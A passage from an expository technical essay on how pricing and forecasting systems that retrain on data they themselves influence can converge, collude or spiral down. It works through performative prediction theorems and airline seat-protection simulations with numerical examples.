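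The size of the shocks is a compromise between learning and earning. Near the best price, charging $\Delta$ too much or too little costs $|b|\Delta^2$, so shocks that shrink like $t^{-1/4}$ lose revenue proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ in period $t$ and to $\sqrt T$ in total over $T$ periods. The remaining estimation error costs about the same. Total lost revenue relative to a benchmark is called regret, and Nambiar and colleagues prove that their policy's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. They also prove that no pricing policy can guarantee a slower rate. At this rate, four times as many periods lead to about twice the total loss, so the average loss per period shrinks toward zero.

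The benchmark here is a seller who knows the best linear model. Compared with a seller who knows the true demand, anyone pricing from a linear model keeps losing money, at a rate that depends on how badly the line fits $f(x)$. This loss may be small. In the shop, without the floor, the best linear model would lose about 0.6 a week out of 620. Nearly all the loss in the table comes from misjudging the effect of price rather than from the poor fit of the line.

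Nambiar and colleagues also tested the method on data from a chain of department stores, supplied by the software company Oracle Retail. They report 8 to 20 percent more revenue on average than algorithms that ignore endogeneity. In the detailed results for the four product groups, the gains were 7 to 21 percent over the myopic rule and 3 to 20 percent over shocks with ordinary regression. In one group, where the true effect of price was −0.278, the instrument gave an estimate of −0.279 and the myopic rule settled on −0.085.

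These gains are simulated. The "true" demand was a model the researchers fitted to three years of sales, and its forecasts for these groups were off by about half on average. The gains are also relative to other algorithms, not the retailer's own pricing, and the simulation left out the retailer's markdown rules.

When the baseline was nearly straight, there was little for the method to correct. Ordinary regression estimated the effect at −0.86, and pricing with it earned more than pricing with the instrument. The degree of misspecification also mattered in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025), where regret rose in simulations of a different pricing policy as true demand moved further from the seller's linear model.

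### How a wrong line can find the right price

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, reach a much more favorable conclusion. Their seller faces the same demand curve in every period, with no seasonal changes. The seller wrongly assumes that this curve is a straight line, but still ends up charging the best price on the true curve.

In each stage, the seller charges its current best guess $p_i$ for a while, then a slightly different price for the same length of time. It fits a line to the data from that stage alone, and the best price according to that line becomes its next guess.

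A line through two nearby points has roughly the height and slope of the true curve at that spot. Call the true curve $\lambda(p)$ and the true revenue $r(p) = p\lambda(p)$. Ignoring noise, the next price is approximately

$$p_{i+1} = \frac{p_i}{2} - \frac{\lambda(p_i)}{2\lambda'(p_i)} = p_i + \frac{r'(p_i)}{-2\lambda'(p_i)}.$$

Demand falls as the price rises, so the last denominator is positive. The seller therefore raises its price when true revenue increases with price and lowers it when true revenue decreases with price, even though the line is wrong about demand at almost every price. It can stop only at the best price, where $r'(p) = 0$.

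For example, suppose true demand is $e^{-p/2}$, so the best price is 2. The update is then $p_{i+1} = p_i/2 + 1$, which halves the price's distance from 2 at each step. A seller who starts at 4.5 moves to 3.25, 2.63 and then 2.31.

The proof needs a limit on how sharply the demand curve bends:

$$\frac{\lambda(p)\,|\lambda''(p)|}{2\,\lambda'(p)^2} < 1 \quad \text{at every allowed price.}$$

The left side is the factor by which an update multiplies a small distance between prices. If it stays below 1, the updates converge to the best price from any starting point. For exponential demand, it is at most one half. For a logit curve, the condition holds as long as the chance of a sale stays below three-quarters.

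The price tests also have to shrink, or the seller would keep paying for them and the line would keep measuring the slope over too wide a gap. But if they shrink too fast, noise swamps the difference in sales between the two prices. Besbes and Zeevi therefore lengthen the stages as the tests get smaller. With a suitable schedule, regret is at most a constant times $(\log T)^2\sqrt T$. Here the benchmark is the true best price, so this is a stronger guarantee than the one for random shocks. (A single price is easier to get right than a different price for every season.)

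Fitting only the latest stage matters because old data can come from a part of the curve with a different slope. In simulations with demand of $e^{-p/2}$ and a starting price of 4.5, sellers who used only recent data set prices clustered around 2, the revenue-maximizing price. Sellers who pooled all their data still most often charged about 2.75 after 10,000 periods, which loses over 5 percent of revenue. Pooling isn't always harmful. In another experiment, which covered hundreds of different logit demand curves, sellers pooled all their noisy data. After 1,000 periods they had earned 96 percent of the best possible revenue with large price tests and 80 percent with small ones.

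The seller must also be able to adjust both the intercept and the slope of the line. Besbes and Zeevi consider a seller who fixes the intercept at 1 and estimates only the slope. On one logit curve, a seller who starts at the best price, 2.55, drifts away from it and settles at 3. On a slightly different curve, the price swings back and forth forever, and the seller might well conclude that the market keeps changing. Besbes and Zeevi compare the drift toward a wrong price with the spiral-down effect. The seat forecasts behind that effect are even more rigid, since they assume that the protection level doesn't affect sales at all.

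### Leaving out the competition

Many pricing systems relate a firm's sales to its own price and leave out what rivals charge. Some practitioners have defended this on the grounds that the sales data already reflect the competition. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, who had earlier proved the spiral-down results for seat booking, examine this defence in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (2015). They study two sellers who each fit a demand curve to their own prices and sales, and find that the prices can end up at very different levels.

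Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, use a numerical case that helps to explain why. Each seller's demand is

$$1 - p + \tfrac12 (\text{rival's price}).$$

If both sellers know this and compete, they reach the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. Each charges 2/3 and earns 0.44. If they colluded, each would charge 1 and earn 0.50.

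Now suppose that each seller ignores the other and believes that raising its price by one unit loses $\beta$ sales. When both charge the same price $p$, each sells $1 - p/2$. The price looks best to the seller when sales equal $\beta p$, so both settle at

$$p = \frac{1}{\tfrac12 + \beta}.$$

The true value of $\beta$ is 1, which gives the Nash price. But if the two prices have always moved together, each seller raised its price only when its rival did, and its sales fell by only half a unit for each unit increase in price. Both sellers then estimate $\beta$ at one half and charge 1, the collusive price, even though they haven't communicated and neither knows that its rival's price affects its sales.

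Cooper and colleagues' results fit this pattern. According to *LEGO*, a later paper on learning under price competition, they prove that prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if the sellers know their own price sensitivity, which fixes $\beta$ at the right value. If the sellers are identical and know the intercept instead, prices can converge to the cooperative level. In the example, a line with an intercept of 1 that passes through sales of $1 - p/2$ has a slope of one half. If the sellers must estimate both numbers, prices can settle at many different points, depending on the early prices. Some of these points are better for both sellers than the Nash equilibrium, and others are worse.

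The last result shows what can happen, but not how likely it is. Baek and colleagues point out that Cooper and colleagues obtained it by constructing, for each target price, a short history that keeps the sellers at that price. *LEGO* also questions whether rational sellers would use the myopic rule at all, since the rule can fail even for a monopolist.

Baek and colleagues start their sellers with a period of independent random prices instead. If both sellers begin with similar average prices below 2/3, each charges less than its best reply to the other's average, and both then raise their prices. Because the increases happen together, each seller underestimates the effect of its own price on demand and keeps raising it. Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation between the sellers' prices persists. In the limit of very small initial price variation and a very long run, sellers who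 start from the same average below 2/3 end up charging 1, while those who start between 2/3 and 1 stay at their starting average.

Chance still matters in shorter runs. When both sellers' starting prices averaged 0.66, just below the Nash price, about a quarter of the simulated runs stayed close to it and the rest ended near 1. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston also produced prices above the competitive level. Wider random variation at the start brought prices closer to the Nash price, because more of each seller's price history was unrelated to its rival's.

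### Too little variation, the wrong model, or both

The seller studied by Harrison and colleagues fails only because its prices vary too little. Its model of demand is right, and a few sales at almost any price other than 1 would be enough to tell which demand curve is true.

Besbes and Zeevi's seller with the fixed intercept fails only because its model is wrong. No matter how many prices it tests near its current one, its demand line must still pass through the same wrong intercept. A model can also fail because customers compare today's price with past ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a fixed pricing policy that ignores these comparisons loses revenue in proportion to time.

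The shop has both faults. Giving each kind of week its own baseline would make its model correct, but with prices of 7, 7 and 11, each kind of week has only one price, so the shop could not estimate the effect of price at all. The straight-line assumption hides this problem because it lets the shop calculate an estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Random shocks vary the price within each kind of week, and using them as an instrument lets the shop find the effect of price even with the wrong baseline.

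Correcting either fault can be enough for competing sellers to reach the Nash price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) finds that sellers who include their rivals' prices in their demand models learn the true demand and reach the Nash price. Sellers who ignore their rivals' prices also reach it if they never taper off their price tests. If they do taper them off, as a seller with no rivals should, prices settle at levels that depend on chance. Testing forever loses revenue in every round, so including rivals' prices is the cheaper fix.

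## Proofs for retraining in general: performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for the feedback loop behind bad seat forecasts and demand curves. They don't specify what the model predicts or how people respond to it, so their theorems can apply to any system that retrains on data it has influenced.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecasts remain correct after they are published. Suppose that publishing the forecast $\hat y$ leads to the outcome $R(\hat y)$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the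 diagonal, where $R(\hat y) = \hat y$, so at least one forecast comes true even after everybody has read it.

A forecast can come true and still be a bad basis for decisions. On Eijken's flight, which has sixty seats and fifty flexible customers, the forecast that comes true is that nobody will pay the high fare.

### Stable points and optima

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single forecast with a model that has parameters $\theta$. Its distribution map assigns to each $\theta$ the distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ of the data that appear once the model is in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test case for pricing, in which $\theta$ is a price and demand is normally distributed around a mean that falls steadily as the price rises. Under the distribution map, the same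 model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it.

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$, for example its squared error. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Retraining does not search for this model, because each round treats the data distribution as fixed. If the current model is $\theta_t$, the next model, $\theta_{t+1}$, is the one with the lowest average loss on data drawn from $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$. A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged.

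Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a label $X$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X,$$

so $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the influence of the forecast. Under squared error, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the performative optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

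If $\mu = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the stable point is 0.2. There, for a coin labelled $+1$, the model forecasts heads 70 percent of the time, and heads comes up 70 percent of the time. The optimum is 0.3, where the model forecasts 80 percent but heads comes up only 72.5 percent of the time. The exaggerated forecast still has the lower average squared error, 0.205 against 0.210, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

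Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low loss learning and steering. Switching to the 80 percent forecast would raise the error on the data that the stable model produces from 0.210 to 0.220, so a learner that minimizes error on those data would not switch. The switch lowers the error to 0.205 only because it changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

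A firm can check for a stable point by retraining on its current data and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that there is no such simple check for an optimum, because the firm would need to know how well every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. They also know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, so experiments in this field tend to use invented responses, sometimes added to real records.

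### When retraining converges

If the coin's forecaster starts at the optimum and retrains, $\theta$ goes from 0.3 to 0.225, then 0.206, then 0.202. Each step removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining behaves this way in general if three quantities are in the right proportion.

The first is the sensitivity of the distribution map, $\varepsilon$. It limits how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change, either when a data point moves by one unit or when the model does. Finally, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, so that for every data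 point the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of $\theta$. A loss with positive $\gamma$ is strongly convex. The theorem is that if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

The proof compares two models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slope of the average loss, measured at any one model, differs between the two datasets by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Retraining on each dataset produces the best model for that dataset. At the second dataset's best model, the slope on the second dataset is zero, so the slope on the first is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the slope on the first dataset grows by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from that dataset's best model, the two retrained models are at most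 $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining is therefore a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same model from any start.

For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is just $\varepsilon < 1$.

Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition matters. Suppose the loss is $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and the outcome $y$ is always $\varepsilon\theta$ for the current model's $\theta$. If the current $\theta$ is even slightly positive, so is $y$, and the best fit is $\theta = -1$. That makes $y$ negative, so the next best fit is $\theta = 1$, and the model jumps between the two forever. This happens for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small, because the loss is linear in $\theta$ and has no curvature to limit how far the model moves when the data shift.

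They also simulated a bank that repeatedly refits a credit-scoring model, starting from about 18,000 real credit records. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only slightly, and diverged when they could adjust a lot. Only the lowest sensitivity tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition, but retraining also converged at other small values, so the condition was stricter than necessary in this simulation. The experiment shows only how retraining behaves under the response rule the researchers wrote, which real borrowers may not follow.

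### How good is a stable point?

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ when a data point moves by one unit, then

$$|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}| \le \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

For the coin, with $\theta$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ so that every forecast is a valid probability, $L_z$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 2, so the limit equals $\varepsilon$. In the example, the limit is 0.25 and the true distance is 0.1.

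With a stronger influence, the guarantee can become too loose to rule out any forecast. Suppose the coin has no bias of its own ($\mu = 0$) and $\varepsilon = 0.8$. Because $\varepsilon$ is below 1, retraining converges to a stable point, $\theta = 0$, where the model forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads and heads comes up half the time. The performative risk is $0.25 - 0.6\theta^2$, so this stable point has the highest risk of any allowed forecast. The best choice is to forecast heads with certainty, which makes heads come up 90 percent of the time and cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.10. The theorem allows a distance of 0.8 between the stable point and the best forecast, which is more than the whole range of $\theta$.

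Even when the limit is tight, it applies only to the loss that the model minimizes, which usually measures prediction error. It doesn't cover revenue or whether the people concerned are better off. A bank whose high interest rates push borrowers into default may predict those defaults very well.

### Seat booking as retraining

Littlewood's rule fits into this framework once the airline's loss is explicit. Suppose the airline protects $L$ seats and then counts $x$ high-fare customers. If $x$ is larger than $L$, it believes that each extra customer cost it $p_1 - p_2$, the difference between the fares. If $x$ is smaller, each protected seat that stayed empty cost it the low fare $p_2$. The loss is

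$$\ell(x;L) = (p_1-p_2)\,(x-L)^+ + p_2\,(L-x)^+,$$

which statisticians call the quantile loss. Protecting one more seat saves $p_1 - p_2$ when the count is above $L$ and costs $p_2$ when it is not, so the average loss is lowest where

$$(p_1-p_2)\,P(X>L) = p_2\,P(X\le L).$$

This simplifies to $P(X > L) = p_2/p_1$, which is Littlewood's rule. An airline that applies the rule to the counts recorded under its latest protection level is retraining with quantile loss.

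The convergence theorem does not cover this loss, which falls in a straight line to zero at $L = x$ and then rises in another straight line. It has no curvature on either side of $L = x$, and its slope jumps there. The lack of curvature can matter in practice. Suppose that, at fares of 400 and 100, the count is 50 on some flights and 20 on the rest. The rule protects 50 seats if 26 percent of flights have the higher count but only 20 if 24 percent do, so a change on one flight in fifty moves the protection level by thirty seats.

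With a fixed number of customers and a forecast from the last flight alone, the best fit is simply the last count. On the flight with fifty flexible customers, retraining is therefore

$$L_{t+1} = \max(0,\; L_t - 10).$$

Above ten seats this map has a slope of one. Two airlines that start by protecting 60 and 40 seats go to 50 and 30 and then to 40 and 20, always twenty seats apart, so the map doesn't contract. Perdomo and colleagues use another map with a slope of one to show what happens at the edge of their condition. In their example the outcome is always $1 + \theta$, so each retrained model is one unit higher than the last and there is no stable point. The airline's map has a stable point only because protection can't go below zero. With zero seats protected, the airline earns 5,000 on a flight that could earn 20,000.

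Even if the airline could minimize performative risk, it would still sell every ticket at 100. At any protection level from 10 to 60, ten protected seats stay empty and the loss is 1,000. At level zero, the loss is zero. The level with the lowest revenue is therefore both the stable point and the performative optimum. This happens because the loss counts the ten empty seats as a cost, even though those seats keep the low fare closed. If the airline used lost revenue as its loss, the optimum would be to protect all 60 seats. But it can't calculate that loss for a level it has never tried, because its records don't show who would have paid more.

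The slope of one comes from the assumption that everybody is flexible. Suppose instead that a share $\phi$ of the fifty customers is flexible, that the others buy only the high fare, and that the two groups arrive evenly mixed. While the low fare is open, only the flexible customers take it, so the count at protection levels of 10 or more is

$$X = 50 - \phi\,(60 - L).$$

The slope is now $\phi$. With anything less than 1, retraining converges to a single level from any start.

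| Flexible share of customers | Level where retraining settles | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 17,000 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 |

So retraining can converge here even though the loss function fails the theorem's conditions, but convergence does little to protect revenue. When four in five customers are flexible, the airline reaches a unique stable point where its forecast is exactly right but it earns 60 percent less than it could.

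Including older data can help retraining converge, but the stable points stay the same. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove that the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is the best possible guarantee for retraining on the latest data alone. Under somewhat different assumptions, they also prove that fitting to an equal mixture of the last two datasets can guarantee convergence when the corresponding factor is as high as 1.15. If the airline on the fully flexible flight used its last two counts, each protection level after the first would last two flights instead of one, but protection would still end at zero.

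### Strong feedback and stable signals

The convergence theorem requires the model's influence to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when it is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \alpha f^*(X) + \beta h(X).$$

The first part is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, and the second is the current prediction $h(X)$ multiplied by a feedback strength, for which Hardt reuses the letter $\beta$. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. The signal is the quality of the video, and the feedback arises because the platform promotes videos with high predicted watch times.

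Suppose two videos would hold viewers for 1 and 2 minutes on their merits, and each predicted minute adds 3 minutes of viewing. The platform starts with predictions of 5 and 3, which put the videos in the wrong order. Plain retraining gives 16 and 11, then 49 and 35, then 148 and 107. The predictions grow without bound, and the worse video always stays ahead.

Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions, a standard technique called regularization. The platform minimizes squared error plus $\delta$ times the squared prediction. The best fit is then the average outcome divided by $1+\delta$, so retraining becomes

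$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This converges whenever the size of $\beta$ is less than $1+\delta$, and the limit is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*,$$

a multiple of the signal. However strong the feedback, a large enough penalty controls it.

With $\delta = 5$, the two predictions go from 5 and 3 to 2.67 and 1.83, then 1.5 and 1.25, then 0.92 and 0.96, so the better video takes the lead at the third update. The predictions converge to one-third and two-thirds of a minute. People then watch for 2 and 4 minutes, so the predictions have the right order and ratio but are too small. Regularized retraining recovers what Hardt calls the direction of the signal but not its magnitude.

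If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that the predictions then also converge to the signal's direction, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. If the signal has 10 percent of the weight and the feedback 90 percent, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between prediction and signal by at most 0.9, so after 44 rounds the tangent is at most a hundredth of its initial value. He applies the same idea to language models trained partly on their own output, with fresh human text as the signal.

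The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose that each predicted minute adds 5 minutes of viewing for the worse video and 3 for the better one. With $\delta = 5$, the predictions settle at 1 for the worse video and 0.67 for the better one, which is the wrong order. Raising the penalty to $\delta = 20$ restores the right order, but the platform would have to know that it needed a larger penalty.

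### Feedback strength from two updates

The platform can do better by measuring the feedback. Under Hardt's assumptions, each change in a prediction is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the change before it. Three successive models are therefore enough to find $\beta$, and the signal follows:

$$\beta = (1+\delta)\,\frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}, \qquad \alpha f^* = (1+\delta)f_{t+1} - \beta f_t.$$

For a single item this is division, and Hardt gives a version that combines many items. In the example with equal feedback, the predictions for the worse video were 5, 2.67 and 1.5. They changed by $-2.33$ and then by $-1.17$, half as much, so $\beta$ is half of 6, or 3. The signal is $6 \times 2.67 - 3 \times 5$, which is 1 minute. The method doesn't require the predictions to converge, so it works just as well on the exploding predictions.

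Hardt suggests using these numbers to jump directly to the stable point of unpenalized retraining, $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$. This is a bad idea when feedback is strong. For the two videos, it gives $-0.5$ and $-1$ minutes, which are impossible and in the wrong order. When $\beta$ is above 1, the stable point always has the opposite sign from the signal, so the platform should keep the signal and ignore the stable point.

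### A signal that points down

On the flight with fifty flexible customers, the count at protection levels from 10 to 60 is $-10 + L$. This has Hardt's form, with a feedback strength of exactly 1 and a signal of $-10$. With a single count to fit, squared error and quantile loss give the same level, so his formulas apply. The signal, which is the part of the record that doesn't depend on the airline's model, is the number of customers minus the number of seats. It is unaffected by how much anyone would pay.

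Regularization therefore makes the problem worse. With $\delta = 1$, protection falls from 60 to 25, then 7.5, then zero, in three updates instead of six. The penalty pulls the level toward zero, in the same direction as the signal. Retraining does find the signal's direction, but for a single number the direction is only a plus or minus sign. Hardt's result is useful for ranking many items, but an airline has to know how many seats to protect.

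Perdomo and colleagues penalize distance from the starting model instead of distance from zero, which would keep protection higher. At the same penalty strength, protection that starts at 60 falls to 55, then 52.5, and settles at 50, where the airline earns 17,000. Protection that starts at 20 settles at 10, where the airline earns 5,000, no more than it would with no protection. This penalty pulls the model toward the airline's initial belief, so it helps only an airline that was roughly right to begin with.

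The estimate of feedback strength is more promising. Suppose the airline starts with 40 protected seats. Its next two levels are 30 and 20, so both changes are $-10$, and the formula gives $\beta = 1$ and a signal of $-10$. Together these give the line $-10 + L$, though neither number is a forecast of demand. At $L = 60$, where the low fare is closed, the line correctly gives 50, the number of customers who would pay 400, even though the airline never protected more than 40 seats.

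To do this, it has to read the count at full protection off the line, whereas retraining only looks for the level that reproduces itself. It also has to act before protection reaches zero, because from then on protection stays the same at each update and the formula divides zero by zero.

Random demand is a more serious obstacle. Suppose an airline starting at 60 has 55 customers on the first flight and 45 on the second. Its levels are 60, 55 and 40, and the estimate of $\beta$ is 3. If the smaller group comes first, the levels are 60, 45 and 40, and the estimate is one-third. Hardt's formula assumes that each round has enough data to average out such noise, so the airline would need to hold each level for many flights before changing it.

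More flights would not remove the effect of a trend. On the flight where half of the customers are flexible and the airline starts at 60, a recession that removed five of the fifty customers between the first round and the second would produce levels of 60, 50 and 40. These are exactly the levels on the flight where everyone is flexible and demand is steady, so the estimated feedback would be 1 when the true value is 0.5. Hardt derives the extra terms that a changing environment adds and notes that the ratio of successive updates no longer isolates the feedback without further restrictions on how the environment changes.

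### When a small change in the model has a large effect

All of these results assume that similar models produce similar data. Many organizations break this assumption by acting on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help, and so can greatly change the outcome.

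With a jump of this kind, there may be no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so the retrained model predicts 1. The outcome is then 0, and retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. The squared error is 1 every time, the largest possible.

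If the model fits all the data so far instead of only the latest outcome, its predictions approach one half. After a first prediction of 0, the next ones are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. The error approaches 0.25, the lowest possible performative risk.

This is a special case of a theorem by Farina and Perdomo about online algorithms, which update a model after every observation. Regret, which meant lost revenue in pricing, here means the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, both measured on the data that the algorithm's own models produced. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data it receives. Suppose a learner runs such an algorithm for $T$ rounds, then makes each prediction with a model picked at random from the $T$ it produced. This mixture is stable, meaning that on the data it produces, no single model's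 average loss is lower by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

The proof needs no assumption about how people respond to the model. Each observation is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces, so the recorded losses of the algorithm's models and of any fixed alternative differ from their true average losses only by noise that averages to zero. If no fixed alternative has a much lower recorded loss than the algorithm's models, none has a much lower average loss on the underlying distributions. The argument also works when several learners influence each other's data, as competing sellers do, and a version of it applies when people respond to the whole history of models.

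Stable mixtures can be easier to find than single stable models. Farina and Perdomo cite a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once the influence is above Perdomo's threshold, meaning that computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist in general. But ordinary gradient descent, which moves the model a small step down the slope of the latest loss, finds a stable mixture for any convex loss with bounded slopes. That includes the quantile loss, so this theorem, unlike the earlier ones, covers Littlewood's rule.

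The theorem doesn't help the airline much, because the stability of a mixture is an even weaker reason to use it than the stability of a model. Suppose the airline with fifty flexible customers flips a coin before each flight to decide whether to protect 60 seats or 20. It counts 50 high-fare customers on half the flights and 10 on the other half, and its loss is 1,000 each time. The best fixed level for those counts is 50, with an average loss of 2,000, so the mixture is stable. It earns 14,000 a flight on average, while the other stable policy, protecting nothing, earns 5,000. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two an algorithm will find.

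Gradient descent finds the worse one. The count is below the protection level on every flight, so every step lowers the level. With the step sizes that Farina and Perdomo use, the levels are 60, 40, 26, 14, 4 and then zero. They present their result as a reason why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, and the airline's loop does stop.

They also acknowledge that stable solutions can maximize performative risk, and ask under what conditions a stable solution would also be optimal. On this flight, a protection level of zero is both stable and optimal.

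## Simulations of airline booking under buy-down

In 2001, E. A. Boyd, E. Kambour and J. Tama presented simulations of the spiral in a talk called *The impact of buy down on sell up, unconstraining, and spiral down* at a revenue management conference in New York. Kleywegt and colleagues cite the talk as a demonstration of the effect and add that some practitioners already knew about the problem. They repeat none of its numbers, so the talk is better evidence of when researchers noticed the spiral than of how much revenue it loses. In later simulations, revenue losses range from 7 to 45 percent, but the loop does not cause all of that loss.

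### One hundred seats and 150 customers

Kleywegt and colleagues simulated a 100-seat flight with fares of 1 and 0.7. Customers who buy only the low fare book first, then flexible customers, then those who buy only the high fare. An airline that understood this would close the low fare while the first group was still booking and sell the remaining seats at the high fare. The other two groups have a combined demand of 100 on average, and with that forecast Littlewood's rule gives the best protection level, 95. The airline's model splits the flexible customers evenly between the fares, so it forecasts 75 high-fare customers and gives a protection level of only 70.

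So many people want to fly that the plane nearly always fills. Every seat then earns at least 0.7, and every protected seat earns 0.3 more, so revenue is roughly

$$70 + 0.3L.$$

At the best level, 95, about two protected seats go empty on an average flight, which lowers revenue from 98.5 to about 96.5.

Kleywegt and colleagues used a stochastic approximation algorithm to reset the protection level after each flight. Such an algorithm usually raises the level a little when high-fare sales exceed it and lowers it a little when they don't. At these fares a downward step is 7/3 the size of an upward one, so the level holds steady only if sales exceed it on 70 percent of flights, as Littlewood's rule requires. The level's fall from 100 to zero cut the airline's revenue by about a quarter and took up to about 2,000 flights, or 38 years of a weekly service.

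The collapse depends on what the airline records. Over most of the range, the plane fills and high-fare sales exactly equal the protection level. The usual algorithm treats this tie as a sign that protection is high enough, and lowers the level. If the algorithm instead treated a sell-out as a sign of unmet demand, the same steps would raise the level to 95. A forecast from the empirical distribution of sales would leave a level of 70 unchanged.

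Counting the customers who were turned away would also bring protection to 95, from any starting level. Complete records don't help on Eijken's flight with fifty customers, but here the airline turns away about fifty people per flight, and many of them would have paid the high fare. The collapse in this simulation therefore comes from buy-down and censored demand together, and good unconstraining could have prevented it.

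### A faster collapse

Eijken simulated a flight with the same capacity and fares but only about 100 customers, all of whom the airline counts. Half are flexible and arrive evenly over the booking period. A quarter buy only the low fare and tend to arrive early, and another quarter buy only the high fare and tend to arrive late. The airline starts at the best protection level, which is about 58.

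The protection level fell, on average over 500 runs, under all three forecasting methods that Eijken tried: the empirical distribution, a normal forecast and an exponential forecast. The normal forecast did worst, lowering the level to −12, which has the same effect as zero, and losing 7 percent of revenue in fewer than five flights.

Eijken attributes the speed to the lack of earlier records, which gives the first few flights a lot of influence, but does not explain why the earlier simulation was so much slower. Step size explains much of the difference. A forecaster with no history uses the first count as its estimate, while the algorithm in the earlier simulation changed the protection level by roughly a tenth of a seat per flight.

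The result for the normal forecast also looks like a programming mistake. The program seems to have used the variance as the standard deviation. While the low fare is open, half the people who book are flexible, so the high-fare count averages about $25 + L/2$. Even with no protection it averages about 27, because the airline still counts the customers who buy only the high fare. At these fares, Littlewood's rule sets protection 0.52 standard deviations below the mean of the forecast. Eijken gives the variance of the count as 75, so the standard deviation is 8.7 and the rule should subtract 4.5 seats, which could never produce a negative level. Subtracting 0.52 times 75, or 39 seats, from 27 gives −12, the number Eijken reports.

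The expected counts on this flight give the following results for each forecast.

| Forecast | Level after first flight | Long-run level | Long-run revenue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 75 | 15 | −12 | 7% |
| Exponential | 19 | 11 | 5% |
| Empirical distribution | 54 | 40 | 1% |
| Normal, standard deviation 8.7 | 49 | 41 | 1% |

The two forecasts that cause large losses are both far too wide. When the forecast's standard deviation is 75, the first update cuts protection from 58 to 15, which causes about two-thirds of the eventual loss. That update used a count from a flight with nearly ideal protection, so buy-down had hardly distorted it. Feedback causes the rest of the loss.

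The starting level makes no lasting difference here, because only half the customers are flexible.

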